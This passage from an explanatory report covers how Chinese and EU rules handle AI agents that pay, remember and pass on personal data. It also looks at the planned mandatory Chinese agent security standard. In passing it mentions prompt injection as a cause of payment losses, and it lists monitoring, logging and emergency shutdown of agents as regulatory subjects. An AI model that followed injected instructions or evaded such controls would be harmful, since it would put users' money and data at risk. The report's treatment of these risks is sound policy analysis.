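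The Chinese Opinions and Article 14 also differ in who makes the final decision. The Opinions leave it to the user, who in most consumer products is the person the agent works for. Article 14 gives it to a trained employee of the organization that runs the system, so a job applicant, for example, has to rely on that employee. An agent that orders coffee is not on the high-risk list, so Article 14 does not apply to it, and a customer in Lyon depends on the developer's confirmation rules and on general consumer, privacy and payment law.

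## Payments made by agents

The coffee order stopped at the payment step because the software association's October 2025 standard leaves every payment to the user. Since then, Alipay, WeChat Pay and the card network UnionPay have all built ways for agents to take a greater part in payments.

Payment is the hardest thing to delegate to an agent, partly because it is fast. A shop may take back a wrong purchase, but money transferred to a swindler arrives within seconds and is often gone before the sender notices. Ge Heping, a professor at Nanjing University of Information Science and Technology, said in 金陵晚报's *把自己的钱交给AI管，靠谱吗？* (2026) that it is hard to define how much an agent may spend and for how long, and, when money goes missing, to tell whether the user gave an unclear instruction, the agent misunderstood, or somebody attacked the system. Jiang notes in *AI agents set to revolutionize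 payment biz* (2026) that merchants also have to check that the agent is genuine and that the customer wanted the purchase.

Payment companies also work under much stricter rules than most businesses that use agents. China's regulation on non-bank payment institutions, in force since May 2024, requires them to have a licence and puts the People's Bank of China, the central bank, in charge of supervising them. The regulation describes their business as moving money on instructions that the payer or payee submits. An agent that decides for itself when to submit an instruction does not fit that description neatly. In August 2026 the central bank urged the financial sector to agree on unified rules for agents in payment, according to Caixin's *AI Agent Payment Risks Catch PBOC’s Eye* (2026).

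### Preparing a payment and making one

An agent can fill a shopping basket and take the user to the payment page, where the user verifies the payment with a password or face scan. The Payment and Clearing Association of China calls this agent-assisted payment.

The user can also set conditions in advance, such as "buy these running shoes in size 38 if they drop below 400 yuan", and the agent can then pay while she is asleep. The association calls this autonomous payment under preset conditions. It expects a later stage with broader conditions, in which an agent might keep a household stocked with whatever it needs. The retailer JD.com uses a finer scale, adapted from the one for self-driving cars, which runs from L0 (a person pays) to L5 (full autonomy, still theoretical). JD's protocol concentrates on L3 (supervised autonomous payment) and L4 (highly autonomous payment).

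When a user presets conditions instead of confirming each payment, she approves a rule rather than one price at one shop, and someone else decides whether an offer meets it. If the rule is to buy a certain pair of shoes for less than 400 yuan, a dishonest seller who guesses it could list a poor copy at 399. A spending limit caps her loss but doesn't stop the agent from buying the copy.

### The payment association's convention

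On 24 August 2026 the association issued its Self-Discipline Convention on Agentic Payment Applications, which took effect the same day. It has 34 articles, Caixin reported. It applies to members that manage accounts, process transactions, sign up merchants or clear payments made through agents. Members include commercial banks, clearing organizations and all the major licensed payment companies, according to Yicai Global's *China's Payment, Clearing Association Issues Pact to Prevent Risks From Agentic Payments* (2026). The convention does not directly cover a start-up that only builds a shopping agent, but the start-up needs a member as a partner because only licensed institutions may carry out the core steps of payment.

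User intent is part of the definition. An agentic payment is one in which the agent starts and executes the payment instruction with the user's authorization and according to what she really wants, as People's Daily's *如何给AI支付立规矩？* (2026) explains. The fullest account of the members' duties is 张 (2026), in *严防越权支付行为，探索建立KYA机制！智能体支付应用自律公约正式出台*:

- **Intent and authentication.** Members must strictly verify the user's identity and her wish to make the transaction. They also sign an agreement with her that defines what the agent may do and who is responsible for what.
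- **Knowing the agent.** Banks already have to "know your customer". Members should explore a similar "know your agent" (KYA) procedure, which looks at an agent's model, identity, permissions and behaviour. They should also explore sorting agents into high, medium and low risk.
- **Limits.** Members must use transaction limits and similar controls to stop an agent from overspending.
- **Records.** Members should explore a tamper-proof chain of evidence that covers the user's authorization, the model's decision, the payment instruction and the risk checks.
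- **Responsibility.** Whoever provides the payment service is primarily responsible for the safety of the user's account, transactions, money and information.

Several of these duties are weaker because members only have to "explore" them. One is building a chain of evidence, which a customer who disputes a payment needs more than almost anything else. Being responsible for safety is also not quite the same as promising a refund. Much of how losses are divided depends on the agreement with the user, which the payment company will normally write. But members must handle complaints and give users an easy way to look up information and switch agent payments off.

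Before launching autonomous payments to the public, a member must file with the association and carry out assessments and security tests. It must also provide human support and a way to fall back to ordinary payment. Assisted payments do not require this filing.

The association describes the convention as flexible self-regulation, so it is not legally binding. But the central bank guided the drafting and supervises the companies that have to follow it. A payment company that ignored the convention would probably have to explain itself to its licensing authority, which gives the convention more practical weight than the software association's standards.

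### Alipay, WeChat Pay and UnionPay

WeChat Pay has the most cautious design. Its "AI card", launched on 17 June 2026, keeps the agent's money separate from the user's main balance. Users choose how much to move onto the card and must confirm every order. The description gives no fixed limit, so the agent can spend up to the card's balance. Even if a user approved a bad order without reading it, the agent could not reach the rest of their money.

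Alipay also started by requiring users to confirm. In its AI Pay service, users state a need, confirm the order and authorize the payment, according to bne IntelliNews' *China’s Alipay Launches AI Pay for Autonomous Agents*. They first have to turn the service on with a voice command and an identity check. When Alipay introduced an AI version of its app in June, it said users would personally confirm every step that moved money.

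By September the company had announced functions that let an agent reorder goods on a schedule, order when the price falls below a target, or order as soon as a product is back in stock, according to 智东西. Alipay describes these as automatic orders. They presumably include the payment, since a brief discount could end before the user approved it. A trust system called APASS checks the agent's identity, the purpose of the transaction and the limits of the authorization. It then pays, checks with the user when something is doubtful, or refuses if the agent has clearly exceeded its authority.

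The group's international arm promotes a similar idea abroad. Alipay+'s *Future-proofing wallets for agentic commerce* describes payments made in the background without "manual confirmation for every small transaction", while the user keeps control of budgets.

UnionPay released an open protocol for agent payments in April. It wants agents, merchants and banks to be able to join the protocol on a plug-and-play basis, according to The Paypers' *UnionPay rolls out Agentic Payment Open Protocol framework for AI-driven payments*. In a demonstration in Hong Kong, an assistant from the technology company Evonet compared taxis on the booking platform Hoppa and booked one (UnionPay, 2026). In July, UnionPay announced agent bank cards with 15 banks, and Ping An Bank, Shanghai Pudong Development Bank and Bank of Communications were the first to issue them. Each card's limits and confirmation step probably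 depend on the issuing bank.

The usage figures come from Alipay, not the central bank. Alipay AI Pay passed 100 million users in February 2026, as FF News reported, and in May the company announced a total of 300 million payments. That is about three payments per user at most, so many people had probably tried it only once or twice. In September Alipay reported that the number of purchases people delegated to agents had grown sevenfold in five months. None of these figures shows how many payments went through without a person confirming them.

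Who bears the losses is the least settled part of agent payments. Insurance mainly covers theft. 众安保险's *个人微信支付账户资金被盗损失保险条款（互联网 2026 版）* (2026), a policy for WeChat Pay accounts, covers three kinds of loss, all caused by criminals who steal passwords or identity documents or swap payment codes. The policy would probably not pay if an agent misunderstood its owner and bought the wrong thing, because nothing was stolen. A prompt injection is harder to classify, because a criminal causes the loss but doesn't need to steal a password.

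Older central bank rules may protect users better. The 2015 rules on online payment apply when somebody starts a payment remotely through a computer or phone, which would seem to include an agent's payment. They set daily limits on spending from a payment account's balance, but not on money taken directly from a linked bank card. If the company checks two factors, such as a password and a fingerprint, the limit is 5,000 yuan. If one of the two is a digital certificate or electronic signature, the company and the customer can agree on their own limit. With fewer than two factors, the limit is 1,000 yuan and the company must promise to cover any losses from fraud or similar risks in full. An agent paying while the user is asleep can't supply her fingerprint. Unless her earlier identity check counts, its payments from her balance would fall under the lowest limit, and the company would have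 to cover such losses.

### Buying the running shoes under two schemes

Western companies released four major protocols for agent payments within about a year, each dealing with a different layer of the payment, according to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026). Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, is the most useful for comparison because it deals directly with how to prove what the user wanted. It uses "mandates", digital documents with a cryptographic signature that lets others check who approved them and whether anyone has altered them.

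Suppose the woman wants the running shoes for less than 400 yuan and doesn't want to be asked again. With Alipay, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. She turns on agent payment, proves her identity and accepts the authorization agreement.
2. She chooses the shoes and sets the target price.
3. The price falls to 389 yuan, and the agent places the order.
4. APASS checks who the agent is, whom it is paying for and whether the order is within her authorization. If so, Alipay pays and keeps evidence of the decision.

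Alipay also plans a "wallet agent" that compares the user's original request and budget with what the shopping agent did. It would release the money only after the transaction is complete and the result is confirmed. If this works, mistakes should be easier to reverse because the shop would not yet have the money.

Under the first version of AP2, a similar purchase from a European shop would take these steps:

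1. Her shopping agent writes an "intent mandate". It describes the shoes and the conditions, including the price limit, and has an expiry date. It can also name the permitted shops and require that the goods be refundable.
2. She reads the agent's description of her request and signs the mandate with a key stored on her phone. By default she would still have to confirm the final basket, so she must expressly give that up.
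3. The price drops. The shop receives the mandate, puts together an exact order and signs it, which commits the shop to the goods and the price. If the shop is unsure whether the order fits, it can ask for her to come back and confirm.
4. A "payment mandate" tells the card network and her bank that an agent was involved and that she was not present. The bank can approve the payment, refuse it or ask her to authenticate.

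If she were present, she would sign the shop's final order instead of a description of what she might want. The signed order would be much stronger evidence because it lists the exact shoes and the price.

| | Alipay | AP2, user absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | An authorization agreement and a target price | An intent mandate with goods, conditions and expiry date |
| Who checks the order against it | Alipay | The shop, with the bank or card network assessing the risk |
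| What proves her intent | Alipay's record of her authorization and of its own checks | Her signature on the mandate, which others can verify |

Alipay can see nearly the whole transaction, so it has a good chance of noticing when an agent buys the wrong item. But if the customer complains, Alipay holds most of the evidence and may also owe the customer money. This is a good reason for the payment association to require tamper-proof records rather than only suggest exploring them.

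AP2 spreads the evidence among several parties, and a court could check the user's signature without relying on the payment company. But the signature proves only that she approved text that her agent wrote. "Red running shoes, size 38, under €50" might also describe a child's pair or a bad copy, and the shop has an incentive to interpret that description loosely. AP2 still improves on the Huawei engineers' proposal for delegated tokens in one important respect, by including the user's price limit in the signed record.

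Chinese companies are also involved in the Western schemes. Google named Ant International and UnionPay International among its partners when it launched AP2. In September 2026, Ant International (2026) announced that it had begun working with Visa and Mastercard on a shared framework for recognizing agents. Each network will keep its own verification and payment decisions, so Alipay may still reject an agent that a shop accepts through Visa.

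### Strong customer authentication in the EU

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) generally requires strong customer authentication when a payer starts an electronic payment. The bank or other payment provider must check at least two independent elements out of something only the user knows (such as a password), something only the user has (such as a phone) and something the user is (such as a fingerprint). For an online payment, the check must also be tied to a specific amount and payee, which is called dynamic linking.

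An agent that only prepares a payment causes little difficulty, because the user authenticates at the end as usual. An agent that pays without the user present cannot supply her fingerprint, and giving the agent her password would be hard to reconcile with her duty to keep it safe. Authenticating in advance solves only part of the problem. If she signs an AP2 mandate to buy shoes from the first shop to offer them for under €50, her authentication cannot be linked to a payee or final price, because neither is known when she signs.

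The agent therefore has to rely on an exemption or a different type of payment. Banks may skip the check for online payments of up to €30, until these total €100 or there have been five in a row. They may also skip it for payees on the customer's trusted list, for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, and for payments of up to €500 that score as low-risk, if the provider's fraud rate is low enough. An agent that reorders the same coffee every month fits these rules well. The €49 payment for the shoes from an unfamiliar shop probably needs the low-risk exemption, which the bank can always decline to use.

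Alternatively, the merchant can collect the money, as with a subscription. The customer authenticates once, when she sets up the arrangement, and later payments don't need a new check. This works for a shop's own agent but not very well for one that searches a hundred shops, because she would need an arrangement with each.

If a bank doesn't require strong authentication, the customer generally bears no loss from an unauthorized payment unless she acted fraudulently. The Chinese rule for payments with fewer than two authentication factors works in much the same way, letting a company make paying easier if it accepts the risk. Under both rules, it is hard to decide whether a payment is unauthorized when the agent had a valid mandate but used it badly.

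### The advice that agents should not pay

Company practice has partly moved beyond the software association's position that users should make every payment themselves. WeChat's AI card can still fit that position, since the user confirms each order and is arguably the one paying. Alipay's target-price orders conflict with it if they include payment, because the association's ban also covers password-free payments.

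The payment association's convention matters more here than any single product. Issued ten months after the software association's standard by an industry body working under the central bank's guidance, it allows members to introduce autonomous payment if they file first and proceed carefully. Everyday practice has changed less than the rules. Wang Pengbo, an analyst at the consultancy Botong, told 第一财经 that autonomous payment had not yet spread widely and that most products still only assisted users. An expert interviewed by 张 expects cheap, frequent and standardized purchases such as cinema tickets to come first.

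The old advice still applies to agents that pay by tapping through another company's app. The payment company may not notice that an agent is involved, in which case it has no reason to apply the agent's spending limit or record what the agent did.

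## What agents may collect, remember and pass on

An agent that buys running shoes handles its owner's shoe size, home address and budget, and it may keep them long after the shoes arrive. China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021, governs what the company behind the agent may do with this information. Its drafters modelled it on Europe's GDPR, as Sacks notes.

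The PIPL binds whoever decides why and how to use information about an identifiable person. Four of its rules matter most for agents:

- **Consent.** A company needs a legal basis, usually the person's informed, voluntary and explicit consent. It must ask again if the purpose, the method or the type of information changes. It doesn't need consent for what is necessary to perform a contract with that person, so a ride-hailing company may use a passenger's pick-up point to send the car.
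- **Separate consent (单独同意).** A company that relies on consent must ask specifically, outside its general terms, before it handles sensitive information. This category includes health, biometrics, financial accounts, a person's movements and anything about a child under 14. The same applies before it gives personal information to another company that will decide for itself how to use it.
- **Purpose limitation.** The company must have a clear and reasonable purpose, and everything it does with the information must relate directly to that purpose.
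- **Minimization.** It may collect only the minimum the purpose requires and keep it only as long as necessary.

Once the company has achieved its purpose, it must delete the information. If deletion is technically hard, the company may only store and protect the information.

### Why agents strain these rules

The owner of a ride-hailing app can write down its purpose in advance. This is harder for the provider of a general assistant, because a user may want a car in the morning and help with a letter to her divorce lawyer in the afternoon, and the provider has to state the purpose before she asks for either. "To carry out your requests" would cover almost anything, while a precise list would soon be out of date.

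According to Sacks's summary, the legal scholar Wang Yuan thinks companies using autonomous agents cannot determine the ultimate purpose for which they collect information. That claim is too strong for a single errand, such as getting a car, because the user's request makes the purpose clear. It fits better with information an agent picks up along the way and keeps for later. The usual advice is still to decide the purpose beforehand. Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD, tells organizations to define why an agent will collect and process personal data and to explain this in their privacy statements.

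Wang also argues that generating data blurs the line between collecting and processing it. An agent that books a clinic appointment, orders vitamins and cancels a wine subscription could infer that its user is pregnant. She never told it so, and the company therefore had no point of collection at which to ask for her consent.

Memory makes this worse. During a task, a language model works from its context, the text it has currently been given. Long-term memory is what the agent saves for later tasks, such as a note ("no sugar in coffee"), a summary of a conversation, or vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text so that software can find related passages.

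Data minimization requires data to be necessary for a known purpose, but memory is useful because it helps with tasks nobody has thought of yet. An agent booking a restaurant for tonight needs to know about the user's nut allergy. Keeping the allergy on file makes next month's booking easier, but the agent then holds health information in the meantime. A company could treat remembering as a separate purpose and ask for consent to it, which is roughly what ByteDance did when it left the Doubao assistant's memory off by default.

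An agent also brings together personal information that used to be separate, such as what a bank, a clinic and a food delivery app each know about someone. Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University calls it a privacy paradox that users who want convenience unknowingly gather all this information in one agent. Zhu Dianjun, a Tencent vice-president, told 崔 that data now moves between models, tools, systems and users rather than staying inside one app. Tencent earns a good deal from data that stays inside its apps, but his description is accurate.

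### The TC260 proposal on agents' data

TC260's data security group is considering a standard that deals directly with these problems. It would apply to organizations that design, develop, deploy, operate or maintain agents. SESEC's *TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) describes its four main ideas. Suppose a sales manager asks the office agent to answer a customer's complaint about a late delivery.

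The system checks the agent in real time when it retrieves stored information, calls a tool or writes to long-term memory. Each check tests whether the agent is authorized to take that step and whether it needs the data for its task (data minimization). For example, an agent handling a late order may look up the order, but probably not the customer's payment history, and it has no reason to save her phone number in its memory. An ordinary permission check would only establish whether the agent may use the customer database.

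**Whitelists and minimal context.** The agent may deal only with approved recipients and sends each only what it needs. An outside translation service, for example, gets the paragraph to translate, not the whole session. Developers will find this inconvenient because language models often do better with more background, and sending everything is the easiest design.

**Summaries, vectors and tags are subject to the same requirements as the original data.** If the company has to delete the customer's e-mail, it also has to delete the summary and vectors made from it. This is sensible, since software can often reconstruct much of a text from its vector. But it means the company must record which originals each derived item came from. That is manageable for a summary of one e-mail, but much harder for a note such as "customers in Chengdu complain about the courier", which the agent may have drawn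 from four hundred e-mails.

Critical infrastructure, state authorities and automated high-risk operations need stronger safeguards, including verification by two people where necessary. At a power company, for example, two employees might have to approve an agent's request to send grid data to a contractor. Approval fatigue also affects pairs, especially if each person assumes the other has read the request.

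The memory check is probably the most valuable part, because most other Chinese texts focus on what an agent can access and do. It is also the hardest to automate. Software can recognize a phone number, but deciding whether a remark about a customer's mood should still be in the agent's context next month takes judgment.

### The proposal on AI users' personal information

The same group is considering guidelines on the personal information of people who use AI chatbots or agents. Companies would collect only what basic functions require and get separate consent for sensitive information. They could not use crawlers (programs that copy websites automatically) to gather non-public or unauthorized data. They would carry out regular impact assessments and compliance audits.

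Three of the proposed user rights are unusually concrete. The first is a privacy mode that prevents data from being sent to the cloud, used for training or stored long term. This is much stricter than removing a chat from the user's history. An agent whose model runs on the company's servers could not work in this mode, so the phone would need to run a model itself.

Users could also refuse to have their data used for training with one click, on a control they can reach within four clicks. Anyone can test this on a phone. But by default the company may train on the data until the user objects, which seems to conflict with the PIPL's requirement for explicit consent, unless the company has asked for it elsewhere.

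Finally, deleted data should no longer appear in the system's outputs. A good way to test an agent's memory is for the user to delete her old address and then ask the agent where she used to live. If the company has already trained a model on the address, deletion is much harder, because training spreads information across the whole model. A filter that suppresses the address would pass the test even though the model still contained the information.

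Both texts were still new project proposals in spring 2026, according to SESEC's (2026) agenda. Other projects in the group were further along, with drafts for comment on a revised personal information security specification and on how companies provide data to one another. Neither agent-related proposal appears to have reached public consultation by early December. The planned mandatory standard on agents also covers data collection and use, so some of these ideas could become binding through that standard first.

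China's three state telecoms operators are also working on the subject at ITU-T, a UN body. In August all three proposed guidelines on personal information in agents' interactions, in *Proposal for new work item X.piisg-aii* (2026). China Unicom and China Telecom already support another ITU-T project, *Security guidelines for Artificial Intelligence agent data*, due in the second quarter of 2028.

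### Keeping data on the device

The software association's October 2025 standard, T/SIA 065-2025, calls for agents to process data on the device first (端侧优先). This appears in its clause on minimization, and a later clause repeats it for sensitive user data. If the phone processes the data itself, the company never receives it, so nobody can steal it from the company's servers or train a model on it.

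The word "first" in the standard allows exceptions, but the standard doesn't say when a company may use the cloud. A company could argue that its phone is too weak to interpret a screenshot. The Doubao assistant's developer would need to make that argument because the assistant sent a screenshot to the cloud at every step, and the association lists screen content as sensitive. The assistant's memory fits the standard much better because it stayed on the phone.

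The argument that phones are too weak to process data locally is losing force. The law firm Merits & Tree's July 2026 newsletter reports that seven generative AI services that run on phones completed their filing with the CAC that month. It also reports that several of Samsung's flagship phones will carry a small model from the Chinese company ModelBest. Sacks reports that some in the Chinese debate want to require local processing of chat logs and photo albums, perhaps with grades of risk for different situations.

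The drawback of local processing is that small models make more mistakes. An agent that misreads a name may send a private message to the wrong person, which is a worse leak than a screenshot on a server that deletes it. As a compromise, the phone could crop or black out most of the image before uploading the rest.

The standard also requires agents to tie each permission to one device and one account, so that a second device does not inherit it automatically. This rule might not have helped the Doubao owner whose bank balance appeared on other devices, because it covers permissions and not answers the agent has already given.

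### The July 2026 pact

On 13 July 2026 the Internet Society of China released a self-discipline pact on agents and personal information. The first 31 signatories included Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance's cloud business Volcengine, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). LianShang Group and the delivery company Meituan also signed, according to 雷峰网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026). Officials from MIIT and the market regulator attended the launch, and CAICT's chief engineer, Wei Ran, explained the main provisions.

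The signatories promise to control risks at every stage, including when they collect, store and process data. The PIPL already requires most of this. LianShang's chief executive said the company would build a system to protect personal information throughout an agent's life cycle, but users can't check that promise the way they can count four clicks.

Tencent, Alibaba and Meituan, which refused to let ByteDance's assistant operate their apps, have now signed the same commitments on personal information as ByteDance's cloud arm. The companies evidently find it easier to agree on protecting data than on who gets access to it.

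### A friend's message on the screen

Suppose a woman asks her assistant to book the restaurant a friend suggested on WeChat. The assistant opens the chat and takes a screenshot of the friend's message: "Noodle place by the river, Friday at seven? No beer for me, I'm still on antibiotics after the operation."

The woman may read this and tell a human secretary about it. The PIPL exempts people who handle information for personal or family affairs, but it doesn't exempt the assistant's provider, at least once the image reaches the provider's servers and the provider decides how to process it.

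The provider then has trouble finding a legal basis, because the friend hasn't consented and has no contract with it. The operation is health information, for which the provider would need her separate consent, and it doesn't know who she is. Read strictly, the law doesn't allow the provider to process the screenshot. A court might well be more lenient, since webmail and photo backups have had much the same problem for years and people still use them, but neither of those services reads a message in order to act on it.

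The voluntary texts protect the friend less than one would expect. T/SIA 065-2025 requires the user's consent, not the friend's, and the TC260 guidelines are about AI users, which she is not. The proposal on agents' data protects her better, because its checks depend on whether the task needs the information, whoever it concerns. The restaurant needs only a time and a number of guests, so the assistant should leave her operation out of the request, and a check on memory should stop it from saving that information.

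Minimization therefore protects third persons better than consent does, but it can be too strict. If the friend had mentioned a nut allergy, she would surely want the restaurant to know. After the woman confirms it, the assistant could pass the allergy on for this one booking and then forget it. The woman can't consent on her friend's behalf, but she can judge better than the software what her friend would want.

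If the phone interprets the screen itself, the provider has a much stronger case, because it could argue that it supplied a tool, as the phone's maker did, and never received the message.

### Dynamic consent and its limits

Laws like the PIPL rest on the theory of "personal information control", under which people are supposed to protect themselves by deciding who gets their data and for what. Wang Yuan thinks this fails when an agent's use of data keeps changing, and that patching the existing rules will not fix it. Wang proposes instead that users take part continuously, through "dynamic" consent that they can adjust as the use changes. For instance, a user might allow an assistant to use her location for rides, later extend this to restaurants, and withdraw both when she goes on holiday.

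Asking her each time would tire her with the flood of pop-ups Wang warns about, and it still might not tell her what she is agreeing to. A request to "use your calendar to improve suggestions" gives her a choice but doesn't explain what the agent might infer from three years of appointments or which other services will receive the result, and repeating such requests wouldn't inform her any better. The software association recommends adapting notices to the user and the situation, for example when the user is driving. This makes a notice easier to take in, but it can't add facts that the company doesn't know yet.

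Dynamic consent works better as a set of standing instructions. A user could tell the agent never to keep health information, and the memory checks in the TC260 proposal could enforce that instruction. The agent would ask her again only when a task fell outside her instructions.

Wang also suggests measures that need no attention from the user, including privacy by design and automatic deletion after a set period. Automatic deletion works well for agent memory because a note that nobody has used for six months is probably not worth the risk of keeping. Wang proposes stronger anonymization too, but an agent has to know which person a stored preference belongs to. Anonymization is more useful for training data, although Sacks notes that Chinese experts disagree about which data can be traced back to a person.

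### The GDPR and European guidance

The two laws share most of their principles, but they differ on several points that matter for agents.

| | PIPL | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Using data without consent | For a contract with the person, legal duties and some other listed reasons | Similar reasons, plus "legitimate interests" that the person's own interests do not outweigh |
| Using data for a new purpose | New consent, if the company relied on consent | Possible without new consent if the new purpose is compatible with the old one |
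| Sensitive data | Includes financial accounts, movements and all data on children under 14 | Includes health, beliefs and biometric identification, but not bank details or location as such |

Legitimate interests make the biggest difference for the friend. A provider in Lyon could argue that it has a legitimate interest in helping its customer book a table, that it needs the friend's suggestion to do so, and that this hardly affects her. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, accepted in a December 2024 opinion that assisting users with a conversational agent can be a legitimate interest. The provider still has to show that the processing is necessary and weigh its interest against the friend's rights.

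The argument fails once the message mentions an operation, because legitimate interests alone do not justify processing health data. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the strict rules apply to the whole set. A screenshot is a good example of such a set. European law is more flexible than Chinese law about ordinary data, such as the noodles, but reaches much the same result for health data, such as the antibiotics.

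European regulators have mostly applied general principles to agents. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces a law derived from the GDPR, published an early assessment in January 2026. It warned of purposes defined so broadly that they fit any open-ended task, and of agents that process more data than their instructions require. These concerns are close to Wang's. In July 2026 the European board issued guidelines on web scraping for generative AI, which mainly concerns how developers gather training data. TC260's proposal gives more technical detail on agents, particularly on memory and derived data, but it is still a proposal, while the GDPR has applied since 2018.

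### When the model is abroad

An agent in China may call a model on a server in another country. This is most likely at a multinational whose Shanghai office uses the same agent as its headquarters, because the large American developers generally don't offer their models in mainland China. Each time that agent sends a customer's name abroad for processing, the company exports personal information.

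The company has to tell the customer who will receive the information, why, and how she can exercise her rights. If it relies on consent, it needs her separate consent for the export. It must also assess the risks beforehand. How much more it must do depends on rules that the CAC issued in March 2024, which count the people affected since 1 January of the same year:

- Fewer than 100,000 people and nothing sensitive: no further procedure.
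- Between 100,000 and one million people, or sensitive information on fewer than 10,000: a standard contract with the foreign recipient, filed with the authorities, or a certification.
- Above either of those upper limits: a security assessment by the CAC. Operators of critical infrastructure generally need one for any personal information, and every company needs one for "important data", a category that covers matters such as national security.

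An agent that operates a screen can't easily stay in the lightest tier. A single screenshot showing a bank balance contains sensitive information, and a company that uploads thousands of screenshots can't be sure that they are all free of it. A screenshot of a group chat also exposes everyone in the chat, so the number of people affected can grow much faster than the number of users.

An exemption covers exports of personal data that are necessary to perform a contract with the person, such as booking a hotel abroad. An agent may therefore send a guest's name to a hotel in Paris. Sending her whole request to a model in California to work out which hotel she means is harder to justify as necessary, because a model in China could do that. The company would do better to have a domestic model read the request and to send only the booking abroad.

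A Chinese agent would face the same problem when sending data from Europe to China. The GDPR also restricts transfers to countries without equivalent protection, and it has no exemption for transfers involving only a small number of people. In May 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok 530 million euros, mostly because the company had not shown that Europeans' data was adequately protected when staff in China accessed it. Sacks reports that ByteDance may take its AI phones overseas next. If those phones upload the screen at every step, ByteDance will probably have to process the images in Europe and prevent its engineers in China from accessing them.

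## What makes the rules binding and who answers for harm

Ireland could fine TikTok because the GDPR is a law with penalties. Most Chinese texts on agents have no penalties of their own, so whether a company follows them depends on what else it could lose, such as the right to sell its product, a contract it needs, or its reputation.

| Source of force | Chinese texts on agents | What a company risks by ignoring them |
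|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | The PIPL; the interim measures on humanlike AI services; the mandatory standard on agents, once it is in force | Fines, orders to stop, lawsuits |
| Market access | MIIT's notice on devices with built-in agents; the filing and testing that the Implementation Opinions foresee for sensitive sectors | It cannot launch the product |
| Contract or platform rules | WeChat's terms of service; ByteDance's procedure for refusing screen operation; agreements between payment companies and users | Blocked accounts, lost partners, claims for breach |
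| Reputation | The software association's standards; the GB/Z series; TC260's practice guides; the July 2026 data pact; the Wuzhen convention | Criticism, and perhaps a weaker position in court |

The payment convention falls between two rows, because it is a pledge but the central bank licenses the companies that make it.

The GB/Z 185 series is guidance, and no company has to meet it. According to 第一财经, Fan Kefeng, deputy head of CESI, said the series sets an entry threshold for agents' capabilities, which can make it sound stronger than it is.

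A voluntary standard can still gain legal force. China's Standardization Law requires companies to disclose which standards they follow and makes them liable if their products fall short of those standards. A phone maker that advertises compliance with T/SIA 065-2025 therefore risks legal liability as well as bad publicity if its phones don't meet the standard.

Courts can also use a pledge as evidence of what counts as fair conduct. In 2014 the Supreme People's Court upheld damages of 5 million yuan against Qihoo 360 in an unfair competition case brought by Tencent. The court accepted an industry convention as a reference for the business ethics that companies in the field recognize. A judge could treat the newer pledges on agents the same way, at least where they are specific enough to apply.

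### The planned mandatory standard

In spring 2026 CAC proposed a mandatory national standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Intelligent Agent Applications* (智能体应用安全基本要求). The Standardization Administration approved the project in a notice dated 27 June (国家标准委, 2026), although the news spread only in late July. CAC is in charge, TC260 organizes the work, and China Mobile leads the drafting with CESI and CNCERT.

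The notice names no phone maker, app owner or AI developer as a drafter. But China Mobile isn't neutral, because it sells agents too. Its AI calling service can use more than 20 tools, for example to control home devices or place a call.

According to SESEC, the proposal covers agents on phones, computers and wearables or in the cloud if they can call system or local tools to carry out what a user wants. Manufacturers, developers and operators would all have duties, from design to maintenance. 宜 adds that the standard focuses on products and services for the public. The standard may therefore not cover an agent that a company runs only for its own staff, such as the one that tidied the sales manager's mailbox.

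SESEC lists the main subjects, and most of them leave a difficult choice to the drafters:

- Identity. The national identity code is an obvious candidate, but the accounts of the project don't mention it.
- Use of system permissions and tools. The drafters could adopt dual authorization, reject it or avoid the question.
- Collection and use of data. TC260's two proposals on agents' data and AI users' information cover much of this in more detail.
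- Human intervention in high-risk operations. Somebody has to decide which operations are high-risk and whether a reminder is enough.
- Protection of what goes into and comes out of the agent, which would include defences against prompt injection.
- Logs and monitoring while the agent works. A minimum period for keeping logs would make this easy to check.
- Blocking of abnormal behaviour, and an emergency shutdown.

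The project has 18 months and is due by the end of December 2027. This is the longest period among the 29 projects in the notice, most of which revise old safety standards for farm and workshop machines. The Standardization Administration also ordered an English version, which suggests it wants foreign companies to read the standard. No draft for public comment appears to have come out by early December 2026. Companies normally get some time to adapt after publication, so the duties may not apply until 2028.

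MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) describes the project as part of a move beyond controls on content and training data to controls on systems that act by themselves. TC260's draft guide on interaction between agents, published a month after the approval, is part of the same effort. Companies preparing for the mandatory standard could start with that guide, though there is no guarantee that the two will match.

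### Is it too early for a binding rule?

According to SESEC, some participants in TC260's spring meeting objected that the definition of an agent is unclear, the technology is immature, and binding rules could hold back innovation.

The objection about the definition is a good one, because under the scope that SESEC describes, a voice assistant from ten years ago that sets an alarm might count as an agent. It calls a tool on the phone to do what its user wants. A newer national document, GB/Z 242-2026, could help narrow the scope. China Mobile's Hangzhou research centre (2026), which helped draft it, explained in *中国移动杭州研发中心参编智能体技术要求国家标准* that its framework for agents based on large models is built around perception, cognition, execution, memory and learning. But the definition in the Implementation Opinions leaves out learning, so the two official descriptions still differ on whether learning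 from experience is typical of an agent.

The worry about immature technology is also partly justified, because mandatory standards change slowly. Several of the machine standards due for revision in the June notice date from 2005. That age matters little for a hedge trimmer, but a rule on agents written in 2027 could be out of date by 2029.

宜 gives the other side, arguing that the risks have moved from what AI produces to what it does, and that leaked information, uncontrolled permissions and misused tools are already real threats. The drafters also intend to write requirements that laboratories can test, and to leave reasonable room for innovation. This reply answers the question of urgency better than the question of definition. Early rules do less damage if they specify results and leave the method open. A ban on large payments without the user's decision would still make sense after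 the technology changed, but a requirement to show a pop-up before every action would not. The tests of Claude Code users suggest that such pop-ups would not work very well today either.

### A licence for phones with built-in agents

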